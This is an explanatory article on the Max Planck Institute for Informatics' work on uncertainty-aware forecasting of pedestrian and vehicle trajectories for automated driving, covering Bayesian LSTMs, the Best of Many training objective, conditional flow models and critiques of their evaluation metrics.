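# Research at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics on uncertainty in forecasting people's movements in traffic

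## The forecasting problem and the researchers who worked on it

Trajectory forecasting is the branch of computer vision that predicts where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. Human drivers do this constantly. For example, a driver approaching a pedestrian standing at the kerb has to judge whether that person will wait or step out, early enough to brake. Between 2017 and 2021, Apratim Bhattacharyya, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele, computer scientists at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, built models that make such predictions from sensor data and attach probabilities to them. *Long-term Future Prediction under Uncertainty and Multi-modality* (Bhattacharyya, 2021), the doctoral thesis that gathers most of this work, starts with the same example.

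A forecast used to control a car's brakes has to include positions, because knowing only that someone will cross is not enough to determine where they will cross or whether the car will be there at the same moment. The positions have to be for a definite time ahead, called the prediction horizon. The forecast also needs probabilities, because a system that names only one outcome per pedestrian can be right most of the time and still miss everyone who steps onto the road. For *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020), Herman, Wagner and colleagues recorded 74 hours of inner-city traffic in southern Germany for the car supplier Bosch. Only 7% of the 93,162 pedestrian tracks they extracted crossed the road, even though the team had placed actors along the routes to get more varied encounters. A system that always predicted "stays off the road" would have been right in 93%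 of these cases.

Herman and colleagues also worked out how a car would use the probabilities. The car projects a zone along its planned path, as long as the distance it travels in three seconds. For each future moment, it adds up the probability that the pedestrian will be inside the zone, and it slows down if the total passes a threshold. In cases where nobody enters the zone, the researchers accept a false alarm rate of 2.5% for forecasts one second ahead and 15% for those four seconds ahead. A false alarm at one second means braking hard, while one at four seconds means slowing slightly.

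### How far ahead a car must predict

In *Long-Term On-Board Prediction of People in Traffic Scenes under Uncertainty* (2017), presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2018, Bhattacharyya, Fritz and Schiele argued that forecasts should look at least one second ahead. They pointed out that without anticipation, a driver would have to keep the same large distance from everything, which is impossible in a crowded street. At 25 miles per hour (about 40 km/h), a car covers 11.1 m in one second, which they took to be roughly its braking distance. A car that foresees a collision one second away could therefore just about stop in time.

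The comparison holds on a dry road. Braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances* gives a deceleration of 7 m/s² for a modern car with good brakes, so a car travelling at 11.1 m/s needs about 8.8 m to brake to a stop. That leaves 2.3 m, or a fifth of a second, for detecting the pedestrian, computing the forecast and applying the brakes.

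A human driver takes far longer than that to react, around 1.5 seconds. The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* therefore adds 17 m of reaction distance at 40 km/h, for a total of 26 m, which is 2.3 seconds of travel. On a wet road, braking alone takes 13 m, more than the car covers in a second. Braking distance also grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered in a second grows only in proportion to it. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², the two are equal at about 50 km/h, and above that speed one second is too short even for a machine that reacts instantly. One second is therefore a bare minimum for a fast-reacting system on a dry residential street, and the authors' claim that it would allow safe driving at 40 km/h goes beyond what their arithmetic shows.

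Herman and colleagues note that emergency braking systems work with horizons of one to two seconds, but they put the minimum for automated driving at three. They looked at 2,238 cases in which someone crossed in front of an approaching car and measured the smallest time gap in each, meaning the car's distance from the pedestrian divided by its speed. The median was 2.84 seconds, and only about a quarter of the gaps were under two. An automated car therefore has to predict further ahead to leave people the room they are used to than it would just to avoid hitting them.

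### Uncertainty, with one pedestrian as the example

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the pedestrian will still be at the kerb a second and a half from now, and a 30% chance that they will be two metres into the road. Suppose also that small variations in movement and measurement blur each position by about 20 cm (one standard deviation). A model's predictive distribution is the probabilities it assigns to all possible futures, given what it has observed. A perfect model's distribution would include both positions, with the correct probabilities and the same blur.

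The Saarbrücken group took its terms for the sources of uncertainty from Kendall and Gal (2017), *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Aleatoric uncertainty, which the group also calls observation uncertainty, comes from noise or chance in what the model observes. For example, the software that detects pedestrians in the camera image places the outline a few pixels off, and no two steps are equally long. Recording more pedestrians does not reduce this uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty, is uncertainty about which model is right. If the training recordings contain few prams, several models may fit them equally well but make different predictions about a pedestrian pushing one. More recordings of prams would resolve this uncertainty.

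The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than these definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating image and text classifiers, points out that extra measurements can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Here, a camera sharp enough to show which way the pedestrian is looking might do so. Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that more data of the same kind sometimes cannot reduce epistemic uncertainty at all. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss determines the outcome only in a situation that never occurs in the training data. More recordings of the familiar situation do not reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation of the missing one removes it. By the same reasoning, more film from city centres may not help a model with pedestrians on a country road that has no pavement. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues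 that the two-way split leads to contradictions and proposes a replacement.

The pedestrian's own decision is hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. It looks mostly aleatoric under Kendall and Gal's definitions, because a person who might choose either option remains unpredictable however many other people the training data includes. Bhattacharyya's thesis instead ties it to epistemic uncertainty, because different plausible models predict different futures, so the spread of models represents the spread of futures. An "epistemic" figure in the group's papers may therefore include uncertainty that no amount of data would remove.

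A predictive distribution is multimodal when it has several separate likely outcomes, or modes, such as the kerb and the spot two metres out. In the thesis, the two modes are the pedestrian stopping to let the car pass and the pedestrian crossing while the car yields. A forecast that is a single bell curve centred on the kerb, with a spread of 20 cm, describes the noise correctly but gives practically no probability to the crossing. Widening the curve does not fix this. The bell curve with the correct mean and variance for this pedestrian is centred 0.6 m into the road and has a standard deviation of 0.94 m. It puts 37% of its probability on the strip between 0.5 m and 1.5 m from the kerb, where the pedestrian has a 0.6% chance of being.

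A forecasting model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the pedestrians it gives an 80% chance of waiting, about 80% wait. Bhattacharyya's thesis defines calibration more loosely, as a good match between the variance of the predicted distribution and the observed uncertainty. The difference matters because a forecast like the wide bell curve can have exactly the right variance and still give a probability, 37%, that is wrong by a factor of sixty. Even calibration in the strict sense is not enough. A model that gave every pedestrian in the Bosch recordings a 7% chance of crossing would be calibrated on those recordings but useless to a driver.

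### Scoring a forecast

Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what happened, so lower is better. If the pedestrian steps out, a forecast that assigned this a 30% probability scores 1.20 and one that assigned it 1% scores 4.61 (with natural logarithms). For positions on a continuous scale, the score uses probability density instead of probability, so a score in pixels and a score in metres are not comparable.

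KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. If the scene were repeated many times, the average negative log-likelihood would be 1.39 for the 1% forecast and 0.61 for the correct 30% forecast. The difference, 0.78, is the KL divergence of the 1% forecast from the truth. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a KL divergence when training their on-board model and negative log-likelihood when testing it.

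Average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and true positions, is a more intuitive score, but it can rank the worse forecast first. Ignoring the 20 cm blur, a model that always predicts the kerb is two metres off in 30% of cases, so its average error is 0.6 m. A model that draws from the correct 70/30 distribution predicts the wrong outcome 42% of the time, so its average error is 0.84 m. Herman and colleagues saw the same reversal in an artificial crossing scene with three likely paths. A forecast with a single mode did better on average displacement error, while the true distribution had the best likelihood score.

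### The researchers and their papers

Bhattacharyya began a doctorate at the institute in 2016. The supervisors were Schiele, a director of the institute and professor at Saarland University, and Fritz, who led a research group at the institute until 2018. Two companies joined in later. Christoph-Nikolas Straehle and Michael Hanselmann came from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence, where Bhattacharyya did an internship under Straehle, and Daniel Olmeda Reino from Toyota Motor Europe. The main steps, by the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' page *Apratim Bhattacharyya (PhD Student)* and the thesis, were these:

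- 2016: a workshop paper on extrapolating image boundaries for deterministic motion, with no traffic in it yet.
- 2017: the first traffic paper, on predicting pedestrians from a moving car, at the first Conference on Robot Learning.
- 2018: two papers at CVPR, one on the on-board model with both kinds of uncertainty, the other on a "best of many" training method for models that sample several futures.
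- 2019: a paper at the ICLR conference on predicting whole street scenes, and a workshop paper with Bosch on a more flexible sampling model.
- 2020: a second trajectory paper with Bosch, at the German Conference on Pattern Recognition.
- 2021: Euro-PVI, a dataset of encounters between pedestrians, cyclists and a car in Brussels and Leuven, with Toyota; then the thesis, which Bhattacharyya defended on 24 September.

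Bhattacharyya is now a staff machine learning researcher at Qualcomm AI Research. Fritz works on trustworthy AI at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, and Schiele is still a director in Saarbrücken, according to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' page *Bernt Schiele (Professor)*.

### Four challenges

The thesis organises the work around four challenges. One is forecasting over a long horizon, which means about one second for whole street scenes and up to about four seconds for pedestrian paths. Errors grow with time, so a model has to use whatever it can observe, including other people's movements and, when the camera is on a car, the motion of that car (the ego-vehicle). Bhattacharyya complains of a shortage of data, because most public driving datasets come largely from multi-lane roads in North America or Asia, where pedestrians and the recording car rarely interact.

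Another challenge in the thesis is to express uncertainty through distributions that are calibrated as well as wide. The standard Bayesian methods for obtaining them average over many plausible models, which takes too much computation for large neural networks, so the group looked for approximations that require less.

Multimodality has its own heading because a model can estimate the amount of uncertainty and still miss a mode, as the single bell curve does in the kerb example. Bhattacharyya reports that the group's 2018 on-board model performs poorly when several distinct futures are possible. Its training objective requires every plausible model to explain every recorded case well, which pushes them all towards the average.

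The remaining challenge is exact inference, which means computing the probability a model gives to the true future without approximation. Conditional variational autoencoders, a popular family of models that turn random draws into different futures, are trained to raise only a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, and the gap between the bound and the real value is hard to control. Autoregressive models and normalizing flows allow an exact calculation. Autoregressive models build a prediction piece by piece and are slow to sample from. Normalizing flows reshape a simple distribution through a chain of reversible steps, which makes them fast, but requiring every step to be reversible restricts what they can represent. Bhattacharyya tried to loosen that restriction in two 2020 papers on flows.

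## Two kinds of uncertainty in the 2018 on-board prediction model

The group's 2018 on-board model predicts where a pedestrian or cyclist will appear in the image from a camera on a moving car. It represents each person by a bounding box, a rectangle around them defined by the pixel coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose image coordinates because one dashcam is enough to obtain them. Positions on the ground require a stereo camera or a laser scanner, and the depth measurements tend to be noisy in unfamiliar surroundings.

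The drawback is that a box moves whenever the camera does. Suppose the camera's view is 50 degrees wide and its image is 2,048 pixels across. If the car turns by 10 degrees, a person standing still near the middle of the image shifts by almost 400 pixels. Forecasting the box therefore requires forecasting the car's motion, and the model has a separate part, or stream, for each.

### The odometry stream and the box stream

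Both streams consist mainly of long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory, using learned gates to control what enters the memory, what stays and what comes out. The streams use LSTMs in pairs. In each pair, an encoder condenses the observed sequence into a summary, which is a list of numbers, and a decoder uses the summary to make a prediction for each future frame in turn.

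In the odometry stream, the encoder processes the car's recent speeds and steering angles, while a network with ten convolutional layers condenses the last camera image into 128 numbers. The decoder combines the two and outputs a speed and a steering angle for each future frame. Past motion predicts roughly the first tenth of a second well, and the image helps later because it can show a bend or an obstacle. Adding the image reduced the mean squared error from 0.94 to 0.88 for steering (in squared degrees) and from 0.056 to 0.048 for speed (in m²/s²). The team trained this stream on squared error alone, so it produces a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty.

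The box stream's encoder takes the person's past boxes and the past odometry as input and summarizes them. The decoder uses this summary and the predicted odometry to predict a box for each future frame, with separate variances for horizontal and vertical position. These variances represent aleatoric uncertainty, including jitter from the pedestrian detector. The team estimated epistemic uncertainty by running the box stream many times with different weights.

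### Dropout masks as samples of models

Instead of the single set of weights in an ordinary neural network, a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over sets of weights. This distribution is called the prior before training and the posterior afterwards. The posterior gives more probability to sets that explain the training data well. Because the box stream has roughly 200,000 weights, nobody can compute the exact average of the forecasts from all possible sets, weighted by posterior probability.

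Dropout-based Bayesian inference replaces the posterior with a distribution that is easy to sample from. For each run, the program draws a random mask that switches off about 35% of the units, the dropout rate the team used. Each mask leaves a slightly different network, which counts as one draw from the plausible models. Training adjusts the weights to bring the distribution of these networks as close as possible to the true posterior, as measured by KL divergence.

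Researchers used to apply dropout to recurrent networks such as LSTMs by drawing a new mask at every time step. They did not apply it to the connections that carry memory forward, because noise there builds up over a long sequence. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derived a version that uses one mask for the whole sequence and applies dropout to the memory connections too. In the Bayesian interpretation, a sampled model is one fixed set of weights, so the mask must stay the same from the first frame to the last. The Saarbrücken team adopted this version.

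Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as the training data grows, so one can test whether the spread between masks measures it. Kendall and Gal ran this test on a network that estimates depth from photographs. The average epistemic variance was 7.73 with a quarter of the training set, 4.38 with half and 2.78 with all of it, while the aleatoric variance stayed at about 0.5. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report no such test for pedestrians. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which they fixed in advance. The support for calling the spread "epistemic" therefore comes from the mathematical derivation and from Kendall and Gal's result for a different task.

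### The training loss

The box stream's loss has three parts: the squared error divided by the predicted variance, the logarithm of that variance, and a penalty on large weights. The penalty replaces the KL divergence between the sampled networks and the prior.

The paper's notation is inconsistent about σ, and Bhattacharyya's thesis repeats the problem. The authors put σ on the diagonal of a covariance matrix, where variances belong, but then divide the squared error by the square of that matrix, which would be right only if σ were a standard deviation. Kendall and Gal, whose loss the team adapted, divide by the variance. Only that reading makes the expression a Gaussian negative log-likelihood. For one coordinate with predicted variance σ², it is, apart from a constant:

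(error)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

For an error of 10 pixels, the loss is lowest, at 2.80, when the network predicts a variance of 100, the square of the error. If it predicts a variance of 25, the loss rises to 3.61 because the squared error is divided by too small a number. If it predicts 400, the loss is 3.12 because the logarithm penalises large variances. The network can therefore learn to predict variances from training data that isn't labelled with the correct uncertainty.

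The team also trained the model in stages, starting with short prediction horizons and then lengthening them. This let them use pedestrian tracks too short for the full horizon.

### Adding the two uncertainties

At test time, the team drew 50 masks for each pedestrian. Each mask gives a predicted position and a variance, which define a bell curve, and the predictive distribution is the mixture of all 50 curves. The variance of this mixture is the sum of an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predicted positions, and an aleatoric part, which is the average of the predicted variances.

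Suppose three masks give predicted positions of 96, 100 and 104 pixels for one coordinate. Their mean is 100 and the squared deviations are 16, 0 and 16, so the epistemic variance is 32/3, or about 10.7. If the predicted variances are 9, 11 and 16, the aleatoric variance is their mean, 12. The total variance is about 22.7, a standard deviation of about 4.8 pixels.

The printed formula for a whole box adds up the epistemic part over all four coordinates but counts the horizontal and vertical aleatoric variances only once each, although each applies to two corners. Taken literally, it gives aleatoric uncertainty half the weight it should have. The team then averaged the result over all future frames to get one uncertainty figure per pedestrian.

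### The Cityscapes test

Cityscapes is a collection of video clips recorded from a car in inner cities. The team used 2,975 clips for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing. Each clip has 30 frames and lasts 1.8 seconds. They predicted 15 frames ahead, or about 0.9 seconds, slightly less than the one second they had argued for.

Detection and tracking software produced the pedestrian tracks, with no correction by hand. This makes the test realistic, because a car has to rely on such software. However, the "true" future boxes also contain detection errors, which cannot be predicted.

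The table gives the results with eight observed frames, about half a second. The Kalman filter, a classical method, extrapolates the motion linearly here. The squared error, in pixels, depends only on the mean of each predictive distribution, while the negative log-likelihood depends on the whole distribution.

| Model | Information about the car's motion | Mean squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
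|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | none | 1,098 | not reported |
| Plain LSTM | none | 650 | 7.77 |
| LSTM with aleatoric uncertainty only | none | 750 | 5.54 |
| Bayesian LSTM (both uncertainties) | none | 618 | 4.13 |
| Bayesian LSTM, one stream | past odometry | 546 | 3.97 |
| Bayesian LSTM, two streams | past and predicted odometry | 505 | 3.92 |
| Bayesian LSTM | past and true future odometry | 343 | 3.88 |

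Giving the Bayesian model the car's true future motion (its odometry) cuts the error from 618 to 343. The two-stream model achieves 41% of that reduction, or 113 points, without knowing the future. Using the past odometry accounts for 72 of those points, and predicting the future odometry accounts for the other 41. The paper attributes much of the error that remains with the true odometry to the detector and the tracker.

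A comparison in the paper's appendix separates the effect of the two streams from the effect of modelling uncertainty. A two-stream LSTM without uncertainty modelling has an error of 516, only 2% higher than the Bayesian version's 505, so the full model's accuracy comes mainly from the odometry. The Bayesian part has a much larger effect on the negative log-likelihood, which improves from 5.15 to 3.92, so the Bayesian model gave what actually happened a density about 3.4 times as high, on (geometric) average.

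Some of the Bayesian model's advantage may have little to do with uncertainty. Dropout is also a standard way to stop a network from fitting noise, and the paper gives this as one reason for the better results. Enlarging the LSTMs from 128 to 512 units raised the plain model's error from 650 to 705, because that model fitted the detector's noise, while the Bayesian model's error barely changed (618 and 619).

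### Better likelihood, worse predictions

The LSTM with only aleatoric uncertainty does much better than the plain LSTM on likelihood (5.54 against 7.77) but worse on squared error (750 against 650). The plain LSTM uses the same noise level for everyone, so its bell curve is too narrow for a cyclist swerving nearby and too wide for someone standing far away. Predicting the variance case by case fixes this, which improves the likelihood even if the predicted positions are no better. Part of the gap in likelihood may also come from the plain LSTM's constant noise level, since a poorly chosen value would hurt its score.

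Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the error is larger because the aleatoric variance compensates for the missing epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal had similarly found that when they modelled only one kind of uncertainty, it partly compensated for the absence of the other. But this does not explain why the predicted positions get worse.

*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes a mechanism that would explain it. Training on squared error corrects each prediction in proportion to its error, so an error of 50 pixels has ten times the effect of an error of 5. With the likelihood loss, the effect is the error divided by the predicted variance. If the variances match the squared errors (2,500 and 25), the effects are 0.02 and 0.2, so the easy case counts ten times as much as the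 hard one. The network improves on easy cases, lowers their predicted variance and so gives them still more weight, while treating hard cases as noise.

In Seitzer and colleagues' simplest demonstration, a network trained this way failed to fit a sine curve after ten million updates, while training on squared error took 100,000. In a dataset of a robot-like agent pushing objects, the examples that got little weight in training were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions. To correct this, they multiply each example's loss by a power of its predicted variance, which restores some of the weight of the hard examples.

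Nobody has checked whether this happened in the 2018 experiment, but the results are consistent with it. It would be a problem in traffic, where the hard cases include people who suddenly change direction. The Bayesian LSTM uses the same kind of loss and still has a lower error than the plain LSTM, so dropout seems to have more than offset the problem in that model.

### The car's motion as a single estimate

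Even the two-stream model does not fully capture the uncertainty at a T-junction, where the car will turn either left or right. The odometry stream outputs one sequence of steering angles. Because the team trained it on squared error, its best prediction when both turns are equally likely is their average, straight ahead, even though the car will turn. All 50 runs of the box stream use different masks but receive this same sequence, so the odometry stream never explicitly passes on the uncertainty about the turn. The box stream can learn to widen its distribution when the odometry looks like an approach to a junction, but it has no access to the image. Drawing several steering sequences, some to the left and some to the right, would solve this problem more directly.

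The paper shows one skewed predictive distribution with high epistemic uncertainty and describes it as capturing uncertainty in the vehicle's motion. Calling this uncertainty epistemic is questionable because more recordings would not resolve it, just as they would not resolve uncertainty about the pedestrian's decision at the kerb. An automated car, however, has usually planned its turn already, so the result with true future odometry (343) may be a better guide for it than the two-stream result, at least as long as the car keeps to its plan.

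### Comparisons with other models

The paper also compares the Bayesian LSTM with the Social LSTM, a well-known pedestrian model from 2016. The Social LSTM's distinctive feature is social pooling, which lets the networks for neighbouring pedestrians exchange information, but according to a footnote, the version with pooling did not converge on this dataset. The team instead tested a version that predicts each person separately. Its squared error on the centres of the boxes was 1,514, compared with 695 for the Bayesian LSTM. The team attributes this poor result to the way the model was trained. It received true positions at every step during training but had to build on its own predictions at test time, so its errors accumulated. The comparison does not show whether modelling interactions between pedestrians helps.

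The Bayesian approach did less well in an independent test. In *A Novel Benchmarking Paradigm and a Scale- and Motion-Aware Model*, Rasouli (2023) compared five models on PIE, a dataset of six hours of driving video. The models predicted 1.5 seconds ahead from half a second of observation. The Bayesian LSTM had a larger squared error than a plain recurrent network in every scenario except the one where pedestrians were walking and then stopped. Its error was 542 when the car drove straight and 5,274 when the car turned. PedFormer, which receives the car's speed and rate of turning, had errors of 248 and 1,422.

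Rasouli's description of the Bayesian LSTM mentions no odometry, so the tested model was probably the box stream alone. If so, the large errors on turns support the 2018 paper's argument that a forecast must account for the car's motion. They also cast doubt on whether dropout makes the predicted positions more accurate. Rasouli did not measure likelihood, where the Bayesian model had its clearest advantage.

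The 2018 scores are now out of date. In *MUSCLE-NET*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a squared error of 28 on PIE for forecasts one second ahead, where a 2019 baseline had 200. Their figure is the error of the best of 20 forecasts, on different videos, so it cannot be compared with the 505 from Cityscapes. Their network keeps the basic elements of the 2018 model. It takes in past boxes and the car's speed, along with the pedestrian's body pose, and makes a rough first forecast with a predicted mean and variance before refining it. When they replaced that first step with a single prediction without a variance, the results were worse.

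### The "empirical error bound"

Finally, Bhattacharyya and colleagues examined whether the model's uncertainty can warn of large errors. They plotted the uncertainty of each test forecast against its squared error and found that both the aleatoric and the epistemic part rise with the error. The largest error at each level of total uncertainty also rose with the uncertainty, both overall and separately for forecasts 5, 10 and 15 frames ahead. They concluded that the predicted uncertainty "upper bounds the error" and called the relationship an empirical error bound.

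In the same plot for the model with only aleatoric uncertainty, the points are more scattered, and the largest errors rise very sharply as the predicted uncertainty increases. This is good evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty together give a better warning than aleatoric uncertainty alone.

The plot is not evidence of a bound in the usual sense, which would have to hold for new pedestrians as well. Adding forecasts to a sample can raise its largest error but cannot lower it. Suppose that at some level of uncertainty, one forecast in 1,000 is disastrously wrong. A test set with 200 forecasts at that level would have an 82% chance of containing none of them, and the plot would then show a misleadingly low maximum. The relationship was also derived from the same test clips used to demonstrate it. A stricter test would set the bound using one set of recordings and count how often forecast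 errors on another set exceed it.

The plots also do not show that the uncertainties are the right size. If every predicted variance were ten times too large, the points on the logarithmic axes would all shift by the same distance and the correlation would be just as strong. A car could still use such a model to rank pedestrians by how unpredictable they are, but it could not use the variances to calculate the probability that a pedestrian will be in its path.

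## Predicting several possible futures

A pedestrian who has just walked over a zebra crossing may turn left or right. In such cases, the on-board model tends to predict the average of the two turns. In *Accurate and Diverse Sampling of Sequences based on a "Best of Many" Sample Objective* (2018), Bhattacharyya, Schiele and Fritz instead trained a conditional variational autoencoder, so that some random draws give a left turn and others a right turn.

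### The conditional variational autoencoder

As in the on-board model, an encoder LSTM summarizes the observed path, x. The decoder produces a future path, y, from this summary and a latent variable z, here a list of 64 random numbers. Because z stays the same for the whole path, it can determine overall properties such as speed and direction. To make ten forecasts, the program draws z ten times from p(z), a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve centred on zero in each of the 64 dimensions).

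The probability the model gives to the true future is an average over all possible values of z:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z, x) p(z) dz

Nobody can compute this integral exactly, and an estimate from a few random draws is erratic because most draws produce paths far from the true one. Training therefore uses an additional recognition network, which receives the true future and proposes values of z that should reproduce it. Call the distribution of its proposals q(z). At test time the future is unknown, so z has to come from p(z) again. To keep the two distributions similar, the objective subtracts the KL divergence between them. With T draws, training maximises

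(1/T) Σ log p(y|zᵢ, x) − KL(q‖p)

The first term averages logarithms, so a single bad sample can outweigh a good one. Suppose two draws give the true path likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.001. The average of the logarithms is −3.80. Two mediocre draws with a likelihood of 0.03 each score better, at −3.51, although the average likelihood of the first pair is eight times as high.

A recognition network that produced only a narrow range of z would avoid bad samples, but the KL term pushes its distribution towards the wide Gaussian. Some samples then produce a left turn for a person who turned right. The easiest way to reduce the penalty for these errors during training is to make the predicted paths more alike, but the purpose of sampling is to predict different futures.

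### The "Best of Many" objective

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted an objective that is satisfied with one good sample. They start by writing the log-likelihood in terms of the recognition network's proposals:

log p(y|x) = log ∫ p(y|z, x) · [p(z)/q(z)] · q(z) dz

The mean value theorem for integrals allows them to move the ratio in square brackets outside the integral, as long as they evaluate it at the right point, z′:

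log p(y|x) = log ∫ p(y|z, x) q(z) dz + log [p(z′)/q(z′)]

They do not know z′, but the last term cannot be smaller than its minimum over all z, so putting in the minimum gives a lower bound. The minimum is also hard to estimate, and they replace it with −KL(q‖p). Estimating the integral from T draws then gives

log [(1/T) Σ p(y|zᵢ, x)] − KL(q‖p)

The logarithm is now outside the average. For the two samples above, the first term is −1.38 instead of −3.80, so the bad sample does little harm. The last change is for numerical reasons. The likelihoods of poor paths can be too small for a computer to represent, so the authors keep only the largest one:

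max log p(y|zᵢ, x) − log T − KL(q‖p)

In the example, this gives log 0.5 − log 2 = −1.39, almost the same as the full average.

Replacing the minimum with the KL term breaks the lower bound on the log-likelihood, because −KL(q‖p) is the average of log(p/q) under q, and an average is never below the minimum. Suppose z has two equally likely values, with likelihoods 0.5 and 0.001. The true log-likelihood is then −1.38. If the recognition network assigns 90% probability to the value with likelihood 0.5, the many-sample objective is −0.80 − 0.37 = −1.17, which is higher than the true log-likelihood. Training can therefore raise the objective without raising the likelihood, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

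Fragkiadaki, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *Motion Prediction Under Multimodality with Conditional Stochastic Networks*, had already proposed a loss that draws K samples and penalises only the one closest to the true future. They drew the samples from the same distribution as at test time, with no recognition network and no KL term. The Saarbrücken group argued that this makes training erratic, because getting a good sample then depends on luck. They tested the methods on completing handwritten digits from the first ten pen movements. The negative log-likelihood was 97.11 with the earlier loss, 96.42 with the standard objective and 95.63 with Best of Many, so the differences were small.

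### Results on the Stanford Drone dataset

The Stanford Drone dataset contains overhead videos of pedestrians, cyclists and cars on a university campus. The models were given 2.4 seconds of each path and predicted the next 4.8. The table gives errors in pixels at one-fifth of the original resolution. For the two models that sample, the error is the "oracle top 10%", the average error over the 10% of samples closest to the true path.

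| Model | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without images | 1.08 | 2.57 | 4.70 | 7.20 |
| LSTM with images | 0.84 | 1.95 | 3.86 | 6.24 |
| Autoencoder with images, standard objective | 0.71 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 5.06 |
| Autoencoder with images, Best of Many | 0.80 | 1.77 | 3.10 | 4.62 |

The fair comparison is between the two autoencoders, because the plain LSTMs make only one forecast each and so cannot benefit from having the best samples picked out. Best of Many has a 9% lower error than the other autoencoder at four seconds but a 13% higher error at one second. The paper does not discuss this reversal. One possible explanation is that a person's possible paths rarely diverge much within a second, so varied samples help little, and training with an objective that ignores poor samples reduces precision somewhat.

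### The Shotgun baseline

In *Back to square one*, Pajouheshgar and Lampert (2018) showed that a method with no learning could match these scores. Their "shot gun" baseline uses no images and extends each path in ten fixed ways. Five vary the direction (straight on, or 8 or 15 degrees to either side), and five vary the speed, from standing still to several weighted averages of the recent speed. Its errors at one, two, three and four seconds were 0.7, 1.7, 3.0 and 4.5, slightly lower than those of Best of Many at every horizon.

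The Shotgun also did better than Best of Many on likelihood. *Conditional Flow Variational Autoencoders for Structured Sequence Prediction* (Bhattacharyya, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2019) lists a negative log-likelihood of 91.6 for the Shotgun and 126.6 for Best of Many. The size of this gap is doubtful, though, because the 2018 and 2019 papers may have estimated likelihood differently. The 126.6 matches the figure in the 2018 paper, and an unregularised version of the 2019 model scored 96.2 despite larger errors than Best of Many at every horizon. Pajouheshgar and Lampert had already objected that the 2018 estimate improves with more samples.

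The Shotgun does well because the oracle error counts only the most accurate forecasts. With ten forecasts, the top 10% is a single path, so a method can do well by spreading its forecasts over the common possibilities so that one of them is close.

Any best-of-N error has this weakness, and it also doesn't test whether the predicted probabilities are right. For example, the pedestrian at the kerb has a 30% chance of stepping out. One model predicts 30% and another predicts 60%. If each draws 20 futures, more than 99.9% of the time both will include at least one in which the pedestrian waits and one in which the pedestrian crosses. Their best-of-20 errors will be practically the same, but a car using the second model would brake for this pedestrian far too often.

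In an appendix, Bhattacharyya and colleagues argue that scoring the top 10% of samples is harder to cheat than scoring only the best one. They spread guesses evenly over all directions within 135 degrees of the current one. When they increased the number of guesses from 50 to 500, the error of the closest guess at four seconds fell from 4.5 to 4.2, but the top 10% error stayed at 6.2 because a tenth of the guesses have to be close. The two models of the kerb would still get almost the same score, though, since both put well over a tenth of their samples on each outcome.

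Pajouheshgar and Lampert recommended scoring probabilities directly. Their network gives every pixel in the image a probability of being the person's next position, draws one of the pixels, and repeats this for the next step. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of the pixels along it, so it doesn't have to be estimated from samples.

### A latent distribution that depends on the past

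The 2018 model draws z from the same Gaussian whether a person is walking along a straight path or approaching a junction. The decoder therefore has to turn samples from a single-peaked distribution into one future in the first case and several separate futures in the second. Fragkiadaki and colleagues had let the Gaussian's mean and variance depend on the observed images, but the distribution still had only one peak.

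In the 2019 model, the latent distribution can have several humps, and their number and position depend on the observed past. The program draws Gaussian noise, ε, and passes it through 16 reversible layers, which together form a conditional normalizing flow. Each layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged. A small network uses that half and the observed past to compute five coefficients, a, b, c, d and g, for each number in the other half. In the direction from latent variable to noise, the layer computes

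ε = a + b·z + c / (1 + (d·z + g)²)

The fraction bends an otherwise straight line, which allows the layers to split a single peak into several. To generate a forecast, the program solves the equation, a cubic with one real solution, for z. Because every step is reversible, the program can calculate the density of any z exactly from the density of the noise. If the layers compress a region to half its volume, for example, the density there doubles. Computing the KL term during training requires this density.

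The flow initially made training unstable because it could improve the objective by shrinking the latent distribution instead of fitting the data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues prevented this by fixing the variance of the recognition network's output distribution. On Stanford Drone, the model had an error of 3.5 at four seconds and a negative log-likelihood of 84.1, both clearly better than the Shotgun's. Without images, its error was 3.6, compared with 3.9 for a simpler version that replaced the flow with a mixture of three Gaussians. Most of the improvement over Best of Many therefore came from using a latent distribution with several peaks that depend on the past, and less from the flow itself.

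Rare manoeuvres caused another problem. In HighD, a dataset of vehicles filmed by drone on German motorways, only about 10% of the paths involve lane changes or interactions. The observed past is usually enough to predict that a car will drive straight on, so training can produce a decoder that ignores z and never predicts a lane change, a failure known as posterior collapse. To prevent this, the group removed the decoder's direct access to the observed past, so that it receives this information only through z.

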